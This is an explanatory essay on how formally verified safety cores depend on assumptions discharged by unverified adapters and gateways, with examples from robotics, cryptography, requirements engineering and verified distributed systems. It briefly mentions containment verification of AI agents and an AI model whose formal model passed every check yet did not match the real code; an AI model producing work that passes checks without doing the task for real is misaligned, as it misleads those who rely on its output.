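# Whether a formally verified safety core stays safe behind unverified adapters and gateways

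## What a verified core proves, and what it takes for granted

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a program behaves as a written specification requires. Unlike a test, which checks the program only on chosen inputs, a proof covers every input the specification describes. Engineers have verified operating-system kernels, compilers, cryptographic libraries and robot controllers. They usually verify only a small part of a larger system, because proofs take a lot of work and most software is large. When that part decides whether an action is safe, it is called a verified safety core. The rest of the system, most of it unverified, delivers the core's inputs and carries out its decisions, so the safety of the whole system depends a good deal on what happens at the boundary between the two.

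Any verification involves a specification, an implementation and a proof. The specification states in formal logic what the program must do. The implementation is the code that runs. The proof is a chain of logical steps from the meaning of the code to the specification, and "machine-checked" means that a separate program, the proof checker, has checked every step. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* defines formally verified software in these terms. Because of the checker, nobody has to trust the author of a proof. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that if a language model writes a nonsensical proof, the checker rejects it and the model has to try again.

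Language models have changed how much work formal verification takes. According to Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026) in *Pre-QED*, the seL4 microkernel, a small operating-system kernel of about 8,700 lines of C, took roughly two person-years to build and twenty to verify. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude, the company's model, proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Lim and colleagues, who studied that work closely, conclude that the bottleneck has moved from how to prove things to what to prove. The label "verified" is becoming common, and Keles (2026) complains in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, with some justification, that people mean very different things by it.

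### The core and its neighbours

The verified core is the component whose code or model has a machine-checked proof that it meets a written specification. Unverified adapters and gateways surround it. An adapter turns raw data (bytes, sensor signals, the output of a language model) into the typed inputs the core accepts, or turns the core's outputs into effects. A gateway relays traffic between networks or systems and may translate, reorder, delay or drop messages.

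*From Rocq to Metal* (2026) describes an application that signs transactions on a Ledger Flex, a hardware wallet. It proves properties of the application's logic in Rocq, a program for writing and checking proofs. Two unverified adapters surround that logic. An "event poller" feeds it events, and an "effect interpreter" carries out its decisions. One of the proved properties is that the parser neither drops nor reorders any of the bytes it receives. The parser would still satisfy this property if the event poller gave it the wrong bytes.

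So the poller belongs to the trusted base, which is everything that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold in the deployed system, proved or not. The trusted base tends to be larger than the word "verified" suggests. The list in seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* includes about 340 lines of assembly code for ARM processors, about 1,200 lines of code that start the kernel, the hardware itself, and the correct behaviour of any device that can write to memory without going through the processor. It omits the compiler, at least for processors on which automatic tools have checked the compiled binary. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (Ho, Fournet and colleagues, 2026) lists the compiler among the assumptions behind its proofs about SymCrypt, Microsoft's cryptographic library. It also assumes that code calling the library's functions meets their stated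 preconditions. *SoK* (2026), a survey of verification for zero-knowledge proof systems, concludes more generally that two verified products can rest on very different assumptions.

The specification is in the trusted base too. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), an account of security software that AI agents wrote and proved, identifies the remaining risk as a correct proof of a wrong specification, and relies on a human to check the specification against the published standard. If the proof is about a model of the code, someone must also show that the model matches the code. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes a benchmark whose makers asked Claude for a formal model of the consensus code in Etcd, a distributed database. Claude essentially returned the textbook algorithm from the original research paper. The model passed every check but had little to do with Etcd.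 Formal models written by leading AI systems scored near 100% on syntax but around 46% on conformance to the real code.

The seL4 developers think an error in the proof checker is very unlikely, and they advise anyone worried about the proof to worry about its list of assumptions instead.

### A theorem with an "if" in it

Theorems about verified cores nearly all have the same form. Let *f* be the core, *A* its input assumption (a condition on inputs that the proof takes for granted) and *G* its guarantee (what the core does when the assumption holds). The theorem is then:

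for every input *x*, if *A*(*x*) is true, then the output *f*(*x*) satisfies *G*.

*A* and *G* together make up the core's contract, and engineers can fit the contracts of neighbouring components together.

The report by Ho and colleagues gives a very small theorem of this kind, simplified from SymCrypt. The function `reduce` finds the remainder when a number *x* is divided by 3329, a prime used in the encryption standard ML-KEM. Division is slow, so the function multiplies *x* by 1,290,168 (2³² divided by 3329, rounded up), shifts the product 32 binary places to the right to estimate the quotient, and subtracts 3329 times that estimate from *x*. The theorem assumes that *x* is smaller than 6,658 (2 × 3329) and guarantees that the function finishes without an error and returns the correct remainder.

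The theorem does not cover *x* = 6,658. The function still gives the right answer there and for more than two million values after it. But the multiplier is slightly too large because it was rounded up, and the error grows with *x*. At *x* = 2,173,836 the estimated quotient is 653 when the true quotient is 652, so the subtraction goes below zero and the program fails.

The theorem remains true even though this input violates its assumption, because a conditional is true whenever its "if" part is false. The output for such an input may be right or wrong, and the theorem does not establish which.

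Sometimes nobody has written the assumption down. Lim and colleagues construct a small library with functions to open, read from and close a data stream, and a test program that opens a stream, reads once and closes it. One can prove that the test program never crashes on any input up to 64 megabytes. Yet a client that reads 40 bytes twice from a 64-byte stream runs 16 bytes past the end, because the library compares each request with the stream's total length instead of the number of bytes left. People normally use such a library to read in pieces. The theorem doesn't list "each client reads only once" as a hypothesis, because that condition comes from the choice of test program.

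An assumption can also be impossible to satisfy, which makes the theorem worthless on every input. Tolmach and Klaus take an example from *FaithformBench* (2026), a benchmark by Cornish and colleagues for AI systems that translate informal mathematics into formal statements. The benchmark included a deliberately false step, that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct value is 45). One system declared *x* to be a natural number in its translation. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the hypothesis is never true, and the false step can be proved from it, as can any other conclusion.

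This mistake also occurs in real projects. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) reports that the formal version of an entry from the DLMF, a standard reference work on mathematical functions, had contradictory hypotheses, although a translation back into ordinary language had passed as faithful. The project now runs an automatic check that replaces the theorem's conclusion with a meaningless placeholder and tests whether the proof still goes through. If it does, the hypotheses are probably contradictory. Any verified core ought to pass this check, but the check works only because a contradiction is visible in the theorem itself. It cannot detect when a particular warehouse or aircraft fails to meet an assumption that other inputs can satisfy.

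### Four assumptions that people run together

A core needs its inputs to meet at least four separate conditions, which are often summarized as "the inputs are good." In a robot, for example, the core might read the distance to the nearest obstacle and then permit or refuse a speed.

| Assumption | Meaning | One way it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Well-formed input | The input has the right type, format and range | The sensor sends 65535 as its code for "no echo", and the adapter passes this on as a distance |
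| Faithful input | The input correctly reports the state of the world it claims to describe | Someone knocks the sensor askew, and it measures the distance to a wall beyond the obstacle |
| Fresh input | The input is recent, in order and not a repeat | The gateway loses contact with the sensor and keeps resending the last reading |
| Complete mediation | Every safety-relevant effect passes through the core, with no path around it | A technician's handset drives the motors directly |

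Separating them matters because they call for different evidence. A program can check form from the value alone, and the core can do this as its first step. A receiver can judge age only if the sender attached a time or a running count, and a time helps only if the two clocks agree. Faithfulness is harder still to check, since nothing about the number 5 shows whether the obstacle is really 5 metres away. Checking inputs can't establish complete mediation, because an engineer could find every message that ever reached the core correct and still learn nothing about the handset.

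Careful papers distinguish what they prove from what they assume. *Access Control as Verified Parse Constraints* (2026) describes a verified gate that sits behind a chain of unverified network software and decides which requests may proceed. It lists nine assumptions in a table. One concerns data format and requires that a reserved number never occur as a genuine identifier. The component that prepares requests for the gate enforces this. Three others concern the deployment, and the claim that no request can bypass the gate depends on them. These three include an acknowledgment that the seL4 configuration in use is not the fully verified one. *Containment Verification* (2026) likewise makes its guarantee for deployed AI agents conditional on every external effect available to the agent passing through the verified boundary.

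### A robot that takes feet for metres

Faithfulness is the easiest of the four to overlook. The following example, which starts from a real verification, shows that a proof can be sound even when faithfulness fails. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) uses the theorem prover KeYmaera to prove that a robot obeying a distance rule never hits a stationary obstacle. The theorem extends the conditional form given above to motion. If the robot starts in a state that meets the assumption, it stays clear of the obstacle in every possible run of the controller and physics together.

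For a robot that holds its speed *v* steady between decisions, their rule reduces to

*d* > *εv* + *v*²/(2*b*)

where *d* is the distance to the obstacle, *b* the deceleration that the brakes deliver and *ε* the longest time that can pass before the controller reacts. The first term is the ground the robot covers before braking begins, and the second is the ground it covers while braking. *ε* has to include sensor delay, computing time and actuator delay, so it amounts to a freshness assumption with a number attached. Mitsch and colleagues note that without such a bound the robot would not be safe, because its control might never run.

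Now suppose that a warehouse robot has a verified governor, a small program between the route planner and the motors, with a reaction time of 0.5 s and brakes good for 2 m/s². It permits a speed *v* only if

*d* ≥ 0.5*v* + *v*²/4.

(Using "≥" instead of ">" keeps the arithmetic simple by allowing the robot to stop just touching the obstacle.) The governor takes *d* in metres. During maintenance, someone replaces the sensor with one that outputs feet. The gateway between the sensor and the governor passes on the number without the unit, as it always has.

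The robot drives towards a pallet 5 feet away, and the governor receives "5", which it treats as metres. It permits any speed *v* for which the stopping distance, 0.5*v* + *v*²/4, is at most 5 m, so the limit is about 3.58 m/s. At that speed the robot needs 1.79 m to react and 3.21 m to brake. The pallet is actually 1.52 m away, and for that distance the same rule allows only about 1.66 m/s. At 3.58 m/s the robot reaches the pallet after 0.43 s, before the brakes begin to act at 0.5 s, and hits it at full speed.

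A format check would have found nothing wrong, since 5 is an ordinary distance in a warehouse. A time stamp would not have helped either, because the reading was fresh. Mitsch and colleagues also prove versions of their result that tolerate sensor error up to a stated bound, but a bound chosen for ordinary sensor noise might be a few centimetres, and this reading is off by almost three and a half metres.

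It may seem odd that a robot with a proof of safety should crash while the proof stands. The oddity goes away once one sets out the argument that leads from the proof to the robot's safety:

1. If its input is well-formed, the governor permits only speeds for which *d* ≥ 0.5*v* + *v*²/4.
2. The input *d* is well-formed.
3. The input *d* is the true distance in metres to the nearest obstacle.
4. That distance is current, to within the delay that the half-second allows for.
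5. The motors never exceed the speed that the governor permits, no other device can drive them, and the brakes deliver 2 m/s² when the governor calls for them.
6. Therefore the robot stops before it passes the obstacle.

The argument is valid, and the proof checker has examined step 1. In the warehouse, steps 1, 2, 4 and 5 were true and step 3 was false. One could prove a bigger theorem that includes the physics and has steps 2 to 5 among its hypotheses, which is closer to what Mitsch and colleagues did. This would usefully make the dependence on those steps explicit, but it would not have saved the pallet, because a theorem with a false hypothesis implies nothing about what happens in that warehouse. Mitsch and colleagues say of their own method that a proof can show that a model has no bugs of the kind in question, but not that the model is realistic.

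To discharge an assumption is to show that it holds, through a further proof, a check at run time, or the way someone has built and maintains the system. The theorem about a verified core still holds whatever the unverified adapters and gateways do, but the system stays safe only if someone discharges the theorem's assumptions.

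## How assumptions about inputs are written down and discharged

The most direct way to discharge a core's input assumption is to make it the guarantee of the component that feeds the core. Suppose an adapter with contract (*A*₁, *G*₁) passes its output to a core with contract (*A*₂, *G*₂). If every value that satisfies *G*₁ also satisfies *A*₂, then whenever the adapter's input satisfies *A*₁, its output satisfies *A*₂ and the core's output satisfies *G*₂. The pair therefore has the contract (*A*₁, *G*₂). Someone must still discharge *A*₁ by examining whatever feeds the adapter.

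### Refinement, composition and circles

When an engineer replaces a component, the old argument still works if the new component's contract refines the old one, meaning that it "assumes less and guarantees more", as *A Model for Probabilistic Reasoning on Assume/Guarantee Contracts* (2008) puts it. The new warehouse sensor's contract did not refine the old one, because it guaranteed a distance in feet instead of metres.

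*Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* (2026) gives the standard definitions for any number of components. *A* and *G* are now sets of behaviours, where a behaviour is a complete record of how the system's variables change over time. One first "saturates" each contract by adding to *G* every behaviour that lies outside *A*. This makes no difference to which components meet the contract, since a contract already permits anything when its assumption fails. Two saturated contracts then compose into a contract with

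*G* = *G*₁ ∩ *G*₂ and *A* = (*A*₁ ∩ *A*₂) ∪ (every behaviour outside *G*).

The last term discharges the assumptions. For example, an adapter might assume nothing and guarantee that the distance is in metres, which is all the core assumes. Any behaviour in which the distance is in metres satisfies both assumptions, and any other behaviour lies outside *G*, so *A* contains every behaviour and the pair assumes nothing. *Pacti* (2023) describes the reverse calculation, called the quotient, which takes the contract wanted for a whole system and the contract of the part that already exists, and gives the contract that the missing part must meet. For a team with a verified core and no adapter yet, that contract is the adapter's specification.

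A problem arises when two components each assume what the other guarantees. Suppose a range sensor is accurate as long as the robot moves slowly, and a governor keeps the robot slow as long as the readings are accurate. Both contracts still hold when the robot is moving fast and the readings are wrong, because both assumptions then fail. The composition formula therefore establishes only that the two conditions hold together or fail together, not that they hold.

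The stronger conclusion needs a starting point and a delay. If the robot starts at rest, each reading depends only on the speed up to that moment, and each new speed depends only on earlier readings, then the first reading is accurate. The current reading is accurate if every speed so far has been slow, and the next speed is slow if every reading so far has been accurate, so by induction every speed is slow and every reading is accurate. *AGREE Users Guide* (Gacek, Backes and colleagues, 2013), the manual for a tool that checks contracts automatically, also allows circular definitions only when a delay breaks the circle. It rules out definitions such as *X* = 2*a*/*Y* and *Y* = *X* + *d*, which may have no solution or infinitely many.

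A delay is still not enough for guarantees that something will eventually happen. If two components each guarantee to send a message after receiving one from the other, both can meet their contracts without ever sending anything.

### Three components wired two ways

*Cyber Assured Systems Engineering* (Cofer, 2022), a slide deck from the aerospace company Collins, illustrates composition with a toy three-component system.

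| Component | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| A | input < 20 | output < 2 × input |
| B | input < 20 | output < input + 15 |
| C | none | output = first input + second input |
| Whole system | input < 10 | output < 50 |

Gacek and colleagues use the same example and describe how its components are connected. The system's input goes to A. A's output goes to both B and C, B's output goes to C, and C's output is the system's output.

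If the signals are whole numbers, the system's guarantee holds. The largest permitted input is 9, so A's output is below 18, or at most 17, which satisfies B's assumption. B's output is below 32, or at most 31, so C's output is at most 17 + 31 = 48.

With real numbers the guarantee fails. The tool finds a counterexample with an input of 9.5 and an output of 50. A may output 18, which is below its limit of 19, and B may then output 32, which is below its limit of 33. C adds them and gets 50, but the guarantee requires an output below 50. In general, for an input of *x*, C's output can get arbitrarily close to 4*x* + 15, which is almost 55 for inputs just under 10. The manual suggests restricting the input to values below 8 and leaves the exact cutoff as an exercise. The cutoff is 8.75, since 4 × 8.75 + 15 = 50.

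The system's guarantee depends as much on how the components are connected as on the type of number they exchange. If B takes its input directly from the system's input instead of from A, then A's output is below 20 and B's is below 25, so C's is below 45 and the guarantee holds for real numbers too. The contracts in the table are the same in every version, so an engineer who re-routes one connection, or an adapter that starts to pass on decimals, can void the system's guarantee while every component still meets its own contract.

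In Cofer's scheme, each layer's contracts must follow from those of the layer below, and each component's contract at the bottom layer must follow from the component's code. A proof about a verified core belongs to the bottom layer.

### From inputs to the world

In a physical system, the chain of contracts ends at a sensor. Parnas and Madey (1995), in *Functional documents for computer systems*, describe this end of the chain with four groups of quantities. Monitored quantities *m* are facts about the world, such as the true distance to an obstacle. Inputs *i* are the values in the computer's input registers. Outputs *o* are the values the software writes to its output registers, and controlled quantities *c* are the facts the system is meant to influence, such as the robot's speed.

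Five relations connect them. IN relates *m* to *i* and describes the sensors. SOF relates *i* to *o* and describes the software. OUT relates *o* to *c* and describes motors, brakes and other actuators. NAT contains the combinations of *m* and *c* that nature allows, and REQ contains the combinations that the customer accepts. The software is acceptable if, for all values of the four quantities,

IN(*m*, *i*), SOF(*i*, *o*), OUT(*o*, *c*) and NAT(*m*, *c*) together imply REQ(*m*, *c*).

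A proof over inputs concerns SOF, which relates *i* to *o*. The requirement relates *m* to *c*, and neither variable appears in SOF. A complete proof about the software can therefore leave open whether the requirement holds. When the maintenance team changed the warehouse robot's sensor, they changed IN but not SOF.

Parnas and Madey point out that their formula accepts any software behaviour when IN or OUT is false, since nobody can require software to meet the full requirement with a broken device. They suggest adding weaker "fail-soft" versions of IN and REQ. For the robot, the weaker IN might allow the sensor to return nothing, and the weaker REQ might require only that the robot stop.

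Patcas, Lawford and Maibaum (2013), in *From System Requirements to Software Requirements in the Four-Variable Model*, found the original formula too lenient even when the devices work. It accepts a system that produces no output in some situations, because an implication about outputs is true when there are none. In their example, a converter turns a voltage between 0 and 5 into a whole number from 0 to 255, and the software has to double that number and store the result in 8 bits, which can hold at most 255. The voltage never exceeds 2.49, which converts to 127, and 2 × 127 = 254 fits. But the converter is accurate only to 0.03 volts, so 2.49 volts may be read as 129, which doubles to 258 and does not fit. The original formula accepts this design because other readings of the same voltage give correct results. Patcas and colleagues reject it because they require every possible reading to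 lead to an acceptable result.

Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson arrived at a similar picture in the 1990s while studying how engineers write requirements. Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023), in *A reference model for requirements engineering*, write their central formula as

*D*, *S* ⊢ *R*.

*R* is the requirement, a condition on the world. *S* is the specification of the machine, which may mention only the events and states that the machine and the world share, such as a switch closing. *D* is domain knowledge, facts about the world that hold whatever the machine does. The sign ⊢ means that *R* follows logically from *D* and *S* alone.

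*The meaning of requirements* (Jackson, 1997) uses a lift as an example. A sensor switches on when the rising car is 8.25 inches below the floor, and the car coasts up another 8 inches after the motor stops. Both distances belong to *D*. If the specification requires the machine to cut the motor when the sensor switches on, the car halts a quarter of an inch below the floor. If worn brakes let the car coast 10 inches, it halts 1.75 inches above the floor and the passengers trip, although the machine has met *S*.

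### Closing a gap from either side

When an adapter can deliver a value that the core's assumption excludes, an engineer can either strengthen the adapter's guarantee, so that the value never reaches the core, or weaken the core's assumption, so that the proof covers the value. Both are possible for SymCrypt's `reduce` function. A wrapper could reject any number that the function's theorem does not cover, or someone could extend the theorem to every number below the first at which the function fails. For the theorem to cover every 32-bit number, a programmer would have to change the code, for example by making it return an error above that limit.

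A core that assumes nothing about its inputs must do something acceptable with every input, so its guarantee usually weakens to "the right answer or a refusal". This is generally worthwhile for assumptions about an input's form, because the proof then covers a check that would otherwise be left to an unverified adapter. Some developers of AI agents assume nothing about the language model's choices and prove a framework safe for any action it selects.

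Dropping the assumption helps much less with faithfulness. If a governor is designed without assuming that its distance reading is true, it can guarantee safety only at speeds that would be safe at any distance, and there are very few of those. Faithfulness has to come from better sensors on the adapter's side or from comparing several inputs.

### Assumptions that a program checks as it runs

F\* is a programming language in which programmers write specifications and proofs alongside the code. Compilation normally erases the specifications, so if the compiled program calls an unverified library, nothing stops the library from breaking the assumptions in the proof. *Securing Verified IO Programs Against Unverified Code in F\** (Andrici, Ciobâcă and colleagues, 2023) presents SCIO\*, a system that turns such assumptions into run-time checks.

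The main example for SCIO\* is a small web server with a proof that it answers every request. The server passes each request to a handler, which is unverified and may be hostile. The proof assumes that the handler either sends the client a reply or reports an error. One hostile handler reports success without sending anything. To handle such cases, SCIO\* wraps the handler in code that checks a log of past events when the handler returns. If the log contains no reply, the wrapper turns the reported success into an error and the server sends the client an error message, so the theorem holds for the complete program. A second hostile handler tries to reply with "hello", which is not a valid web response. The wrapper checks each reply before it is sent and blocks this one.

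The server also assumes that the handler opens files only in one particular folder. Checking this after the handler returns would be too late, because the handler could already have read a file of passwords elsewhere. SCIO\* therefore makes the handler do all its reading and writing through a library that checks every operation before carrying it out. This run-time check depends on complete mediation, which the type system enforces by preventing the handler from bypassing the library.

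SCIO\* adds no checks when control passes from server to handler, because the proof already covers the server's behavior. Andrici and colleagues acknowledge that the method has limits. Some assumptions have no check that is both precise and efficient. A complete log would grow indefinitely, so in practice the monitor keeps a summary. The theorem also covers only handlers written in a subset of F\*, not those written in ordinary C.

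Access to memory is harder to control than access to files. A program often gives other code the address of a value, called a reference, so that both can change the value. The other code can keep the reference, use it at any later time, and access everything reachable from it. *SecRef* (Andrici, Ahman and colleagues, 2025) gives a few lines of code in which a program hands over one reference and ends up sharing three. Its system labels every new reference private, and the programmer must relabel it as shareable before unverified code can receive it. The labels exist only in the proof and add no overhead when the program runs.

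The example is an automatic grader for a programming course. A student submits code that should sort a linked list, and the grader runs the code, examines the list and records a grade. The proof depends on the student's code leaving the grade alone. The grader doesn't need to check this at run time, because the grade is private, the student's code never receives its address, and the language doesn't let code make up an address. Nothing guarantees that the student's code leaves the list sorted, free of cycles and with the same values as before, so the grader checks those properties at run time.

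All these checks compare things inside the computer. A program can check whether a list in memory is in order, but not whether a stock record matches what is in the warehouse.

A contract whose assumption fails still counts as true, so a monitor that reported only "true" or "false" would report "true" for a robot whose broken sensor violated the assumption. *Assume-Guarantee Contract Example* shows how R2U2, a run-time monitoring tool, avoids this by using a third value, "inactive", for a contract whose assumption fails. Operators should treat "inactive" as an alarm, since the guarantee no longer applies.

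### When two situations give the same inputs

However it is designed, the core cannot use run-time checks to distinguish two situations that give it the same inputs. Suppose a safe situation *s* and a dangerous situation *d* give the core the same input history *h*, meaning every value it has received and when. The core's action depends only on its inputs, so it takes the same action *f*(*h*) in both. If no action is safe in both situations, every possible core is unsafe in at least one of them.

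The argument doesn't depend on how *f* works, so it holds whatever is proved about *f*. Choosing at random doesn't help either, because the core would still choose each action with the same probability in *s* as in *d*. Since no action is safe in both, the probabilities of an unsafe choice in *s* and in *d* would add up to at least 1, so in at least one of the two the core would choose an unsafe action at least half the time.

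In an example from Jackson, a customer wants the lift to cancel a request if the passenger who made it gets out early. Ordinary lift equipment sends the machine the same signals whichever passenger got out, but the machine should cancel the request only if it was the one who made it. No program can meet this requirement unless the equipment is changed.

Patcas and colleagues prove a general version, which they also checked in Coq (since renamed Rocq). An acceptable program exists exactly when two conditions hold. First, the sensors must respond in every situation that the requirements cover. Second, for each input the program may receive, there must be an output whose every possible effect is acceptable in every situation that could have produced that input. The second condition also depends on the actuators. Suppose the same input can come from a situation where a valve must be shut or half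 open and from another where it must be half open or fully open. Half open is acceptable in both, but if the motor can only shut the valve or open it fully, no acceptable program exists.

The warehouse robot is in a better position because some actions are safe whether its reading of "5" means 5 feet or 5 metres. It can stand still or move at any speed up to about 1.66 m/s. To use this, the governor would have to limit the robot to that speed whenever it received "5", even if the pallet really was 5 metres away. If readings could be wrong by any amount, the governor would have to keep the robot still at all times.

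So a safe state is mainly useful if the robot can also detect bad inputs. It can then drive normally while its inputs pass their checks and stop when they don't. A longer history of readings often makes detection possible. If the robot moves forward 20 cm, the reading falls by 0.2 when the sensor outputs metres and by about 0.66 when it outputs feet, so comparing this change with the distance the wheels have rolled exposes the error. The robot also has to be able to reach the safe state in time, which it couldn't do in the warehouse.

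An aircraft in flight cannot stop to stay safe. Suppose ice has blocked the airspeed sensor, but the sensor still gives a normal reading. The aircraft must lower its nose to gain speed if it is about to stall, but doing so could break it up if it is already close to its maximum speed. When no single action is safe in both cases, a proof about the flight-control code cannot help. The engineers must add a second source of airspeed, so that the two situations produce different inputs, or find evidence that the sensor will not freeze.

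### Adding up the risk

Such evidence is rarely conclusive, so engineers put probabilities on it. Number the assumptions from 1 to *n*, and let *B*ᵢ be the event that assumption *i* fails undetected, counting a failure as undetected also if the alarm comes too late for the system to reach a safe state. If none of these events happens, then every assumption held or its failure led to a safe state, and in either case there was no accident of the kind that the theorem rules out. An accident therefore requires at least one of them, and

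P(accident) ≤ P(*B*₁) + P(*B*₂) + … + P(*B*ₙ).

This bound holds whether or not the failures are independent. For two events, the probability that at least one happens is P(*B*₁) + P(*B*₂) minus the probability that both happen, so any overlap makes it smaller than the sum. Suppose that over a year the chance of an undetected failure is 1 in 10,000 for the sensor's unit, 2 in 10,000 for stale readings and 1 in 10,000 for a path around the governor, which gives a bound of 4 in 10,000. If the same careless maintenance job tends to cause all three, the chance of at least one may be as low as 2 in 10,000, but it cannot exceed 4 in 10,000.

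Multiplying the probabilities of separate failures assumes that the failures are independent. Two sensors that each give a false reading one time in a thousand will both be wrong one time in a million if their errors are independent, but a shared power supply could bring that figure back towards one in a thousand. P(*B*ᵢ) is the probability that the assumption fails, times the probability that the monitor misses the failure *given that it has happened*. This second probability may be higher than the monitor's performance on ordinary days suggests, because the monitor may share a fault with the sensor it checks.

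A proof nearly eliminates the sum's term for programming errors in the core. If that term was one in a million and the rest come to one in 10,000, the proof lowers the bound by about one per cent. In that case, the next month of work would be better spent on the adapters. The bound also covers only the assumptions that have been listed.

### Assumption records

Engineers keep that list in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. In its 2009 *Requirements Engineering Management Handbook*, the FAA, the US aviation regulator, asks for the type, range, precision and units of each quantity and the rationale for each assumption. It also asks for a status attribute for each monitored variable, which the software can use to decide whether to rely on the value. A useful record also identifies who is responsible for the assumption and what happens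 when it fails. For the warehouse robot, two such records might read as follows.

| Field | Faithful input | Complete mediation |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption | The distance is in metres and within 5 cm of the truth | Only the governor can drive the motors |
| Owner | Sensor engineer | Site maintenance manager |
| Evidence | Data sheet, and a test against a tape measure after every sensor change | Inspection of the wiring, and a lock on the handset socket |
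| Monitor | Compares the fall in the reading with the distance the wheels have covered | Compares the motors' speed with the governor's last command |
| Response | Stop, and stay stopped until someone repeats the test | Cut power to the motors and alert the owner |

Some assumptions don't need a monitor. Godfrey and colleagues advise weighing how likely each failure is and how serious its consequences would be. In their example, traffic lights prevent collisions only if drivers obey them, cars work and the power stays on. Designers can ignore power cuts where they are rare, but where they are common, a battery can keep the lights flashing red in all directions so that the junction works as a four-way stop. Steel walls that rise at every red light would remove the need to trust drivers, but they would probably be too expensive for any city.

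Records go out of date, as the warehouse robot's would have on the day someone fitted the new sensor. The tools that Cofer describes keep the safety argument inside the engineers' model of the system, so when the model changes, the argument changes too, and a claim may lose its support. This works only for changes that somebody enters in the model. To catch a sensor swap that nobody entered, the owner needs a maintenance procedure that repeats the tape-measure test before the robot goes back to work.

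## Three verified distributed systems and the bugs in their connecting code

An assumption can also be false from the first day a system runs. Some of the best evidence comes from distributed systems, which run one service on several computers so that it survives the failure of any one of them. These computers, called replicas, coordinate over a network that may lose, repeat or reorder their messages, and a replica can crash at any point. Programmers struggle to foresee every combination of these events, so the protocols that keep replicas in agreement are good candidates for formal proof.

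In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) searched for bugs in three systems with machine-checked proofs. IronFleet, from Microsoft Research, and Verdi, from the University of Washington, each make a group of replicas behave like a single server, a property called linearizability. IronFleet uses the MultiPaxos protocol and Verdi uses Raft. The paper that introduced *Verdi* presents the first machine-checked proof that Raft is linearizable. IronFleet's developers also proved that their system eventually does useful work. Chapar, from MIT, stores values under keys and guarantees a weaker property, causal consistency, under which nobody sees an effect without its cause. If Alice uploads a photo and then announces it, a friend who sees the announcement can also see the photo.

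In each system, a layer of ordinary code sits between the verified part and the operating system and handles messages and stored data. Fonseca and colleagues call this set of adapters the shim layer. It is usually a few hundred lines long, in systems of 20,000 to 54,000 lines. Lecture slides from the University of Washington describe Verdi's shim layer as thin and unverified.

### What eight months of searching found

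Fonseca and colleagues read the code and documentation of all three systems, listed the assumptions they could find, and guessed how each might fail. They tested their guesses partly with a fuzzer, a program that subjects other software to random or awkward conditions. Their fuzzer interfered with the network and the file system. When they found a bug in one system, they looked for it in the other two, and they also checked for bugs known from unverified systems. The search took more than eight months.

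"An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems" reports 16 bugs. Eleven were in the shim layer or in what it runs on, two were in specifications and three were in verification tools. None was in a protocol, although the researchers looked specifically for protocol bugs.

Four of the eleven show how different the broken assumptions were.

Verdi's server receives requests over TCP, which delivers bytes in order but does not mark where one message ends and the next begins. A program reads the bytes by calling `recv`, which returns whatever has arrived so far. Verdi's shim called `recv` once and tried to decode the result, because its programmers had assumed that one call returns a whole request. If a request arrived in two pieces, the decoder failed on the first piece and the server crashed. The fix is to store the bytes until the request is complete.

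**A newline turned one command into two.** Verdi's clients sent commands as text, with spaces and newlines separating the parts, and the code did not distinguish a newline that ended a command from one that belonged to the data. In a test, a client asked for the value of a single key whose name contained a newline followed by the text of a second command. The server ran both commands and sent two answers. The client read only the first, so each later answer arrived one request late. When the client asked for key 2, it received the value of key 1. This broke the assumption that the commands reaching the verified code are the ones the client issued, since the second command was well-formed but not faithful.

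Chapar violated causal consistency in a test where the network delivered a packet twice. Its servers send each other updates, each with a record of the earlier updates it depends on, and a server applies an update once it has applied all of those. In the test, client A set a key to "NA" and then to "Request". Client B read "Request" and wrote "Reply" under a second key. The network then delivered A's first update again, so the input was not fresh, in the sense used earlier. The server had already applied everything this update depended on, so it accepted the update and put "NA" back. Client C could now read the reply but not the request that had prompted it, which causal consistency forbids. The algorithm's designers had assumed a network that delivers each message reliably, but Chapar's shim used UDP, which can duplicate packets.

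When a Verdi replica falls behind, the leader builds a list of the log entries that the replica missed. The function that builds the list calls itself to build everything after the first entry, then attaches that entry to the front. Each unfinished call uses some of the stack, a limited region of memory. When a replica was more than 500,000 requests behind, the stack overflowed and the leader crashed. The same replica could then crash each new leader in the same way until the whole group was down.

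The last bug differs from the others because it occurred in a function that Coq had translated automatically from verified source code into the programming language OCaml. The proof covered the list that the function returns but not the memory it uses. The input was valid, since the replica really was that far behind. The false assumption was that the computer had enough stack to finish the calculation. Better checks on incoming messages would not have helped unless they limited the length of the list.

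The remaining seven shim bugs came from equally ordinary beliefs about networks, libraries and disks.

| System | What the programmers assumed | What could happen |
|---|---|---|
| Chapar | The network loses no packets | After one lost packet, a server waits forever for the missing update and its clients see old data |
| Chapar | A message that fails to send leaves nothing behind | A library keeps the start of an oversized message and joins it to a later one, so servers store values that no client sent |
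| Verdi | Every log entry on disk is complete | A crash leaves half an entry, and the server crashes again each time it restarts |
| Verdi | No crash comes between deleting the old snapshot of the data and writing the new one | The server loses the data |
| Verdi | If the snapshot will not open, there isn't one | The system has too many files open, and the server restarts without the data |
| Verdi | Incoming messages fit the buffer | A replica about 200 requests behind receives a larger message and crashes |
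| Verdi | Outgoing messages fit in one packet | A replica about 2,500 requests behind causes the leader to stop answering clients |

Of the eleven bugs, five involved communication, three involved disk operations and three involved resource limits. Nine crashed or hung servers, and three of those could also produce wrong results. The other two, the repeated packet and the snapshot that would not open, only produced wrong results. Verdi's and Chapar's developers set out to prove only that servers never do anything incorrect, so their theorems don't rule out a server stopping altogether. That omission is serious because people replicate a service to keep it running.

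When Fonseca and colleagues reported bugs in Chapar, its developers replied that Chapar guarantees causal consistency if the communication properties stated in their model hold. This is correct, but the network Chapar ran on did not have those properties, so the theorem did not apply to it.

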